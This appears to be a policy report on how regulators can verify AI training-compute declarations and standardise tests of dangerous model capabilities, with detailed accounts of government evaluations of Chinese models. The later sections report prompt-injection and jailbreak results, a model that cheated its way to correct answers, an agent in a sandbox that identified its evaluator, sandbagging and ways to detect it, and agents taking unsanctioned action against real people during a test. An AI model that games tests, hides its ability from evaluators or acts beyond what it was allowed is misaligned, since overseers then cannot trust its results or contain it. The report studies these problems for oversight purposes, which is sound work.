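A regulator could keep the extra work manageable by requiring notification above 10^26 training operations and a few standard benchmarks above 10^24. It would then examine any model in the lower group that scored close to the leaders. This would catch a small but generally capable model, though many more developers would have to do some inexpensive testing. It could still miss a model that was trained specifically to write malicious software and was mediocre at everything else.

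## Checking the compute figures that developers report

Every rule based on training compute starts from a figure that the developer calculates itself. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found that none of them had an independent technical means of verifying the figures. California and New York also leave the calculation to the developer.

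If a developer declares a model but underreports its training compute, regulators at least know whom to question. If the developer never declares the model, they have to find the training run before they can check anything.

### Comparing two estimates

The hardware and architecture methods use different inputs, so a regulator can calculate both totals and check whether they match. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible in the EU, because providers must document their training compute and the Commission can demand the details.

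Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It explains that the model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which does give 9 × 10^24 by the short formula. Officials then learn that the developer used 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives:

10,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

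This figure is 2.3 times the declared one and twice the threshold, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied. The chips may have run at only 18 per cent utilisation, which would be unusually low. Or the main run may have taken only 26 days, with the rest of the time spent on failed experiments, which don't count. But the developer may also have trained on 34 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or used the chips to generate private synthetic data, which does count. Officials would have to ask for the job logs to find out.

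Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is too lenient near a legal limit, because officials would accept a declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 8 × 10^25.

Electricity use provides a third estimate. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, the cluster would use about 20 gigawatt-hours in 60 days and about 9 in 26 days. Daily readings could show whether the chips stopped after 26 days, though not whether they switched to other work.

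All these inputs come from the developer, which could falsify its chip-hours to match a false token count. Comparing estimates is therefore a good way to catch mistakes and careless under-reporting, but officials need evidence from someone else or access to the machines to detect deliberate fraud.

### Records from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing and maintenance. These records show how many chips a customer had, how the company connected them and how long the customer used them. In the example, the bill would show 14.4 million GPU-hours. A run of 9 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent utilisation needs only 6.3 million, so the developer would have to account for the other 8.1 million.

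The bill gives an upper limit on the computing used for the training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. Software can help to distinguish the types of work by using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. If training is rare, however, most of the jobs such a classifier flags may be other work. For example, if 100 of a company's 10,000 jobs were training runs, and the classifier were 95 per cent accurate on both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. No one has systematically tested how well such classifiers work when a customer tries to mislead them.

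No government requires cloud companies to routinely hand over these records for checking declared training totals. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This would work well for an honest developer with a surprising figure, but it adds little if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google.

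### Models that perform too well

A model that performs much better than others with the same declared compute may have used more than its developer reported. Officials can make this comparison without seeing confidential information, and Erben and colleagues suggest it for spot checks on models that are supposedly far below the threshold.

The check is too crude for the example. Mertens and colleagues found a relationship between compute and scores which implies that 2.3 times as much compute would raise a score on MMLU-Pro from 50 per cent to about 57. But they also found that developers' efficiency varies enough to move a score from 35 to 65 per cent at the same compute. A score seven points higher than expected could easily result from good engineering or from learning from a larger model. A high score is therefore a reason to question the developer, but it would be poor evidence for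 a fine.

### Finding undeclared training runs

Governments could impose "know your customer" rules on cloud companies that rent out large amounts of computing, requiring them to check who their customers are, as banks must to prevent money laundering. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, the companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, which take about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million H100-hours.

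The United States proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' large AI training runs, but never adopted the rule. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, and President Biden's 2023 order added reports on large AI training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the resulting rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report their use of the service for large training runs, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Another firm, Baker Botts, says the companies would also have had to certify their checks to BIS every year and been responsible for their resellers' compliance. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department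 of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Ansari thinks Biden's order showed that reporting by cloud companies is feasible in practice, but that claim is too strong because the rule never took effect.

The export rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, so operators have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. But the rule doesn't require anyone to report the size of a training run, and it doesn't apply to American or European customers.

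Officials could also keep a register of large clusters and ask each owner what it has trained. Biden's order required companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, but that duty ended with the order. A regulator can still assemble a partial list from company announcements, permits, satellite images and chip sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres of only about 15 per cent of the chips. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not match to a company, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The 10,000 chips in the example would be about 0.2 per cent of those 4.5 million.

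Satellite images are most useful for large sites, which have distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They conclude that if the computing needed for dangerous capabilities keeps falling, finding hidden capacity will become impractical before other kinds of control do.

An employee may know about a training run that appears in no public record. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive prohibits employers from retaliating against people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues point out that staff at both cloud companies and developers could report breaches. California's SB 53 also protects some employees of frontier developers, mainly those who work on serious safety risks. Officials won't get a reliable compute total from a tip, but they can learn which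 company's records to demand. Whistleblower protection is probably the most useful tool already in law for finding undeclared runs.

| Method | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demanding a developer's own records | In force in the EU |
| Protecting whistleblowers | In force in the EU and California |
| Checking the identity of cloud companies' foreign customers | Proposed in the United States in 2024, not enacted |
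| Licensing chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force in the United States |
| Reporting large clusters | US requirement revoked in January 2025 |
| Verifying the location of exported chips | Part of a US bill awaiting votes |

### Counters, signed logs and location checks

Chips could also produce some of the evidence themselves. Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, on a scale from deployable to speculative. The deployable methods mostly rely on existing records, inspections and administrative controls. The ones that would give two rival countries good evidence about each other's training runs are the least mature.

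An operation counter records how many operations a chip performs, and a regulator could add up the counts for a whole cluster. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but its engineers included them for debugging and didn't design them to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. The counters could help a regulator check a cooperative company's figures, but they would be weak evidence if the company were dishonest.

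Several researchers have designed more secure counters. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) instead propose a separate processor that monitors the AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure that would show if anyone had opened it. They mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, but Ansari cites a finding that no working prototype of a secure on-chip mechanism exists.

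Even with a finished design, replacing existing chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the secure chips would displace the others between late 2030 and late 2034. Changes to firmware, the basic software built into a device, would be faster but less secure.

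Signed logs would record what a chip computed as well as how much. At intervals during training, the chip would save a copy of the model's weights and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes. A cryptographic signature would show which chip made the record. Inspectors could later take two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matches the second copy.

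Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips had done undeclared work and an inspection always revealed it, inspecting 60 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one of them. The chance is about the same whether the cluster has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But inspectors can sample only from chips they know about, and Ansari finds that the methods for checking such logs still need basic research.

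Parts of the technology are already on sale. The H100 has a protected mode in which it can sign a report about the software it is running, using a secret key that Nvidia builds into the chip at the factory. This works for a single chip, but a frontier training run uses thousands. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses such features to keep a credible record of how a model was trained.

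Location checks are closer to use than secure counters. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from a chip within 300 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. He rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new research.

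| Method | Already in products | Prototype or in development | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation counters | Debugging counters in the H100 | External power measurement | Counters that resist tampering by the owner |
| Signed logs | Signed reports from single chips | Software records of how a model was trained | Verified logs of a whole frontier training run |
| Location checks | Secret keys and protected mode in the H100 | Software that measures reply times | Chips that stop working outside an approved region |

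### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips end up. Negotiators have put it and two other chip-export bills into the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

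The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the main options. The choice matters because an attestation from the chips' owner would also be self-reported.

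The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The association's claim that the requirements may be infeasible looks weak, since Ansari also rates software location checks as near-term, but it is fair to call them untested at this scale.

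In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the Act's March text provides for "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear material. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

Whatever form the checks take, they would show where a chip is, not what it has computed. They would help to enforce export controls, but a regulator couldn't use them to determine whether a developer that declared 9 × 10^24 operations should have declared 2 × 10^25. The March text also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place.

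### Secrecy, cost and jurisdiction

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A count of chip-hours reveals little, but the architecture method requires disclosing the size of the model and its dataset, and repeating part of a training run requires access to the weights and data. Petrie and Aarne's processor would check a claim inside the sealed enclosure and report only the result. Until something like it exists, developers have to trust inspectors to keep this information secret.

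The methods vary widely in the time, staff and money they require. Comparing documents takes an official a few hours. Inspecting data centres needs no new technology, but it takes many trained people, and they see only what is there on the day. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would accept 1 to 2 per cent of extra cost for their own hardware in ordinary circumstances, or 5 per cent if regulations required it.

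Legal authority may be the hardest limit for the EU. The Commission can demand documents from any provider that sells a model in Europe, but about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, and so are most chip sellers. To get their records, the Commission would need cooperation from other governments, above all the United States. Governments would be even more resistant to chips that a foreign authority could switch off, since few would let another country control their data centres. A training run that uses several sites or countries is also harder to measure, because the records may be split among several operators or regulators.

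## Standards for testing what models can do

Even a verified count of operations doesn't show whether a model can break into a computer network, so officials also test models directly. A score means little unless the evaluators report which tasks they chose, what tools the model had and how many attempts it made. NIST has begun to write voluntary guidance on these choices.

### How evaluators build a test

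Evaluators first define the ability narrowly enough to score it. "Hacking" is too broad, so the ExploitBench benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. NIST's centre, then called CAISI, used it on a Chinese model in mid-2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test in enough detail to follow each step.

Next, evaluators choose the tasks. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses both narrow exercises at four levels of difficulty and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. A range is closer to a real attack,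 but if the model gets stuck at step 12, evaluators don't learn whether it could have managed step 13.

Evaluators then decide which tools and how much computation the model gets. A language model by itself only writes text, so they connect it to a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. CAISI allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task. In some other tests it limited weighted tokens instead:

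weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × new input tokens + 0.02 × all input tokens

Suppose an agent writes 60,000 tokens and reads 2.55 million, of which 100,000 are new. It uses 60,000 + 23,000 + 51,000 = 134,000 weighted tokens, well below the limit of one million that CAISI set for its hacking exercises.

Safety filters can make a model look less capable than it is, because a blocked request counts as a failure. CAISI therefore measured the American models' capabilities without the filters used in the public versions. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so these scores may still be slightly too low.

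A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the test. They also need a scoring rule, which can give partial credit. ExploitBench has 16 kinds of achievement, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any program the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the percentage of available achievements that a model reached, which shows progress that a count of complete exploits would miss. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.2 per cent.

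### What a score generalises to

The last step is to state how far off the score could be. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 5 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on each side, which covers the true rate about 95 per cent of the time, runs from 50 to 70 per cent. Using 400 tasks would halve the standard error. A rival model that solved 70 of 100 tasks would not be clearly better, because the standard error of the 10-point difference is nearly 7 points.

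Which accuracy rate counts as the true one depends on what the evaluator wants to know. AI 800-3, a NIST report from early 2026, distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, according to Executive Gov. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

Suppose the model always solves the same 60 tasks in a 100-task benchmark and always fails the other 40. Every repeat of the test gives a score of 60 per cent, so the evaluators know its benchmark accuracy exactly. But the model might solve 55 or 66 of another 100 tasks of the same kind. The estimate of its generalised accuracy still has a standard error of 5 points, which only testing on new tasks can reduce. A security agency nearly always needs the generalised figure, because the networks it worries about are not in the benchmark.

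To estimate it, AI 800-3 promotes generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale, but the analyst treats the tasks' difficulties as a random sample from a wider population. The more the difficulties vary, the less certain the result is for new tasks. According to Executive Gov, these models measure uncertainty more precisely only if the analyst specifies them correctly. This is a limitation because evaluators rarely pick tasks at random and often pick them because they are hard.

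The distinction affects CAISI's own figures. CAISI reports a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, which is what the simple formula gives for about 2,000 independent results. But the benchmark has only 41 flaws, and the results for one flaw depend on each other, because a model that can't reach the vulnerable code can't do anything further with it. If the model achieved either everything or nothing on each flaw, the standard error would be 6.4 points. The right figure for generalizing to similar flaws in V8 is probably between the two. GLM-5.2 is clearly behind Mythos Preview either way, but the 2.6-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 is too small to show which is better at exploiting other flaws.

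### NIST's guidance and its status

AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, is the broadest of NIST's documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the three parts of AI 800-2: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test models. It considers automated benchmarks useful when time, expertise or money is short, but not sufficient for every purpose. NIST also asked readers which practices were established and which were emerging, which suggests that the field has few settled methods.

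NIST's AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release. It is more a survey than a set of instructions, summarising current practices and difficulties from workshops and a review of published research. Monitoring needs different methods from testing because nobody has an answer key for customers' questions. The provider can also change the model or its filters at any time, so a benchmark result from May may not apply to the service customers use in November.

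The newest document is a draft on uplift studies, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft January 2026; comments closed 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for analysing results | Published report |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Published report |
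| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | First draft; comments until 22 February 2027 |

### Testing people with and without a model

A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory. An uplift study directly tests how much the model helps. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model.

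Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. The standard error is about 6 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 22, and the study hasn't shown that the model helps. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. Recruiting and supervising that many people is expensive, and by the time the results are ready the developer may have released a better model.

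Researchers in medicine and economics have run randomized controlled trials for decades. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) adapt a framework from those fields that covers four kinds of validity. A study has statistical validity if the difference it finds is unlikely to be due to chance, internal validity if the model caused that difference, construct validity if the task measures the ability that matters, and external validity if the result holds for other people and places. They add a fifth principle on transparency and letting others repeat and verify the work. A conference version of the paper turns the five principles into 33 guidelines.

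Several of these standards are hard to meet in studies of AI. Volunteers in the comparison group may secretly use another chatbot, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Volunteers with the model get better at using it during the study, and the provider may update it halfway through. Construct validity is the hardest to achieve for biological weapons, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. They use harmless substitutes and have to argue that success with the substitute predicts success with the real thing.

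The measured uplift from a model also depends on what the model is compared with. A model may give people a large uplift over working from memory and almost none over using a search engine. For a decision about releasing a new model, the most useful comparison is probably with the tools people already have, including older models.

### DeepSeek and the size of the Chinese lag

Most of the detailed results published by NIST's centre, CAISI, are about Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the American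 models. Two months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be the best Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas. The table shows the model's percentage scores on six of these benchmarks and the overall rating that CAISI calculated.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
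|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly private) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
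| Overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the formula above. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

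On this scale DeepSeek V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 is level with American models only two months old. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. That makes CAISI's estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, though benchmarks chosen in advance can still happen to favor one side.

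CAISI gives DeepSeek V4's rating a 95 per cent margin of 28 points. The best American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress. Switching from one set of benchmarks to the other changes the measured lag by six months. The margin therefore omits the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of tests.

CAISI also chose to weight the five areas equally, so abstract puzzles count as much as hacking. An agency that cares mainly about cyberattacks should look at the hacking score separately. For DeepSeek V4, that score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the exercises and used the statistical model to predict the results of the rest.

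The evaluation also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. In 2025 the centre had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The new comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failures.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download it. CAISI found it similar overall to an American model from six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had ranked its programming ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a test Z.ai could not prepare for, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

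CAISI also tested how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build real exploits but stated no malicious purpose. A model that refuses only openly malicious requests won't stop a criminal who phrases the request as routine work. In biology, CAISI measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. It didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer counted as a safety failure.

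As CAISI acknowledges, all these refusal tests understate the danger from open models, because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals. The capability score matters more than the safeguard score for such models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that CAISI found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing GLM-5.3 with its own product, so CAISI's assessment is better evidence on how the two companies' models compare.

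In another test, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). "Twice as good" is hard to interpret without the scores, because doubling a success rate from 20 to 40 per cent multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, while doubling it from 40 to 80 per cent multiplies them by six.

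### The joint test of Kimi K3

The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testing at that stage gives defenders a few days' warning before anyone can run the model without supervision.

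In one part, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack across four sections of a simulated company network, with initial access provided by the evaluators. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. In the other part, on ExploitBench, it produced no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models managed 20, according to The Decoder.

One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 to about 45 per cent. If the true chance were 10 per cent, ten attempts would all fail about a third of the time, and the evaluators would have reported that the model couldn't do the task. An attacker could also keep trying until one attempt succeeded.

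On a real network, though, failed attempts may set off alarms. The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defence, which The Decoder says made it less realistic. The institutes allowed for this in their conclusion, judging Kimi K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", given initial access. The test provides little evidence about whether it could attack a bank with a security team.

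The two results also show why one hacking score isn't enough. A model can fail to exploit a well-protected browser and still get through a poorly maintained office network, which may be all that many criminals need.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the gap in cyber capabilities between open and closed models had shrunk during the year. That fits CAISI's results, which show Chinese models improving but still behind.

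### Leaked answers and saturated tests

If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not, and the model can then score well from memory. Evaluators usually address this by keeping some tests private. DeepSeek V4 scored 5 points below Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench and 16 points below it on the private PortBench. Leaked answers may explain part of the larger gap on PortBench, but PortBench also tests a different skill.

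Private tests have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check them, and evaluators may reveal the questions when they run the tests. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through online services, so the questions passed through computers outside its control. Unless the providers delete the questions, the test may gradually leak to American developers but not to Chinese ones.

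NIST is trying other ways to keep data secret. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In March 2026 it also announced a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, whose software should let evaluators meet the security needs of both developers and the owners of test data.

Benchmarks also stop being useful when nearly every model does well. On the three mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models scored between 95 and 100 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of them, although Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Evaluators can replace easy tasks with harder ones and use item response theory to compare new models with old ones that took different tests, as long as some models have taken both. They can also save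 effort with optstop, an open-source tool from UK AISI that continues testing where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

### Models that underperform, cheat or recognise the test

A model can also score below its full ability if evaluators set it up badly. Drawing out that ability is called elicitation. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without the prompt Z.ai recommends. CAISI checks its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published scores. It still gets lower results on SWE-Bench than other evaluators, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token limits, so scores from different institutes are not comparable.

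A fixed token limit particularly affects models that reason at length. Critics of UK AISI's tests argue that Kimi K3 probably reached the limit before its results stopped improving. The institute accepts that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly. It could address the critics' objection by publishing scores at several limits, which would show whether they were still rising at the highest limit.

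Cheating can inflate a model's score, because an automatic scorer that checks only the final answer counts it as skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found this behaviour in some of its tests. To detect cheating, evaluators have to read the transcripts, which record each step the model took. UK AISI has developed methods for analysing them. Breaking the rules of a hacking test is a finding in itself, but the score should not measure it.

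The most difficult problem is that a model may recognise a test and act differently because of it. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name despite precautions. This shows that a model could find out it was being tested, which is the first condition for deliberately scoring badly (known as sandbagging), but it doesn't show that the agent changed its results.

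UK AISI has tested ways to detect sandbagging. One general approach is to briefly train a copy of the model on correct answers. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, the original probably already had the ability. Evaluators can also remove details that could reveal that the model is being tested, such as odd file names and the institute's network addresses.

The remaining remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can be dangerous. During a routine cyber test, UK AISI found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organisations. An agent that can reach the outside world is harder to fool and harder to contain. Evaluators will probably have to accept that some tests of dangerous skills will be artificial, and treat a poor result as weaker evidence than a good one.

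### International agreement on methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government testing bodies, including the American and British institutes. It published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue the work. The list is a form of cooperation rather than a standard, so no one can certify a test against it.

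Members have also tested AI agents together. In one exercise, Singapore's institute led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led work on cybersecurity. The institutes cared more about the methods than the models' scores because, as UK AISI explains, "small methodological changes" had strongly affected the results of earlier exercises. Until institutes agree on prompts, tools and limits, they can honestly report different scores for the same model.

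The main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have published standards on related subjects. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 gives an overview of testing AI systems. None of the three sets tasks or pass marks for judging whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In January 2026, NIST published a report that listed test methods and metrics among the areas where AI standards are urgently needed.

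### Europe's standards and the code of practice

The EU planned to rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards, but that request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models.

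The AI Act therefore lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard appears. For systemic-risk models, the Commission's 2025 code names four risks that providers must always assess:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over a model

Providers that sign the code agree to test for these risks with methods that other researchers could reproduce. They must try to draw out a model's full ability, including by adjusting its tools and how much computing it can use, and guard against models that deceive their evaluators. In most cases they must also bring in independent outside testers.

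The code is more specific about elicitation than a general duty to test, but it doesn't prescribe benchmarks or pass marks, so two companies can follow it and produce results that can't be compared. It is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, considers how more standardised tests could help the EU decide which models pose systemic risk. It proposes combining a trigger based on general capability with one based on safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model actually produces harmful output. The safety trigger is meant to catch specialised models that general capability scores miss.

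The tests for the second trigger are uneven. One survey that Vanschoren cites covers 144 safety evaluations, but many are narrow and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tests for manipulation are at an early stage. AILuminate, from the consortium that runs the MLPerf speed tests, covers 12 kinds of hazard and mixes public and private prompts so that developers can't simply train on the whole test.

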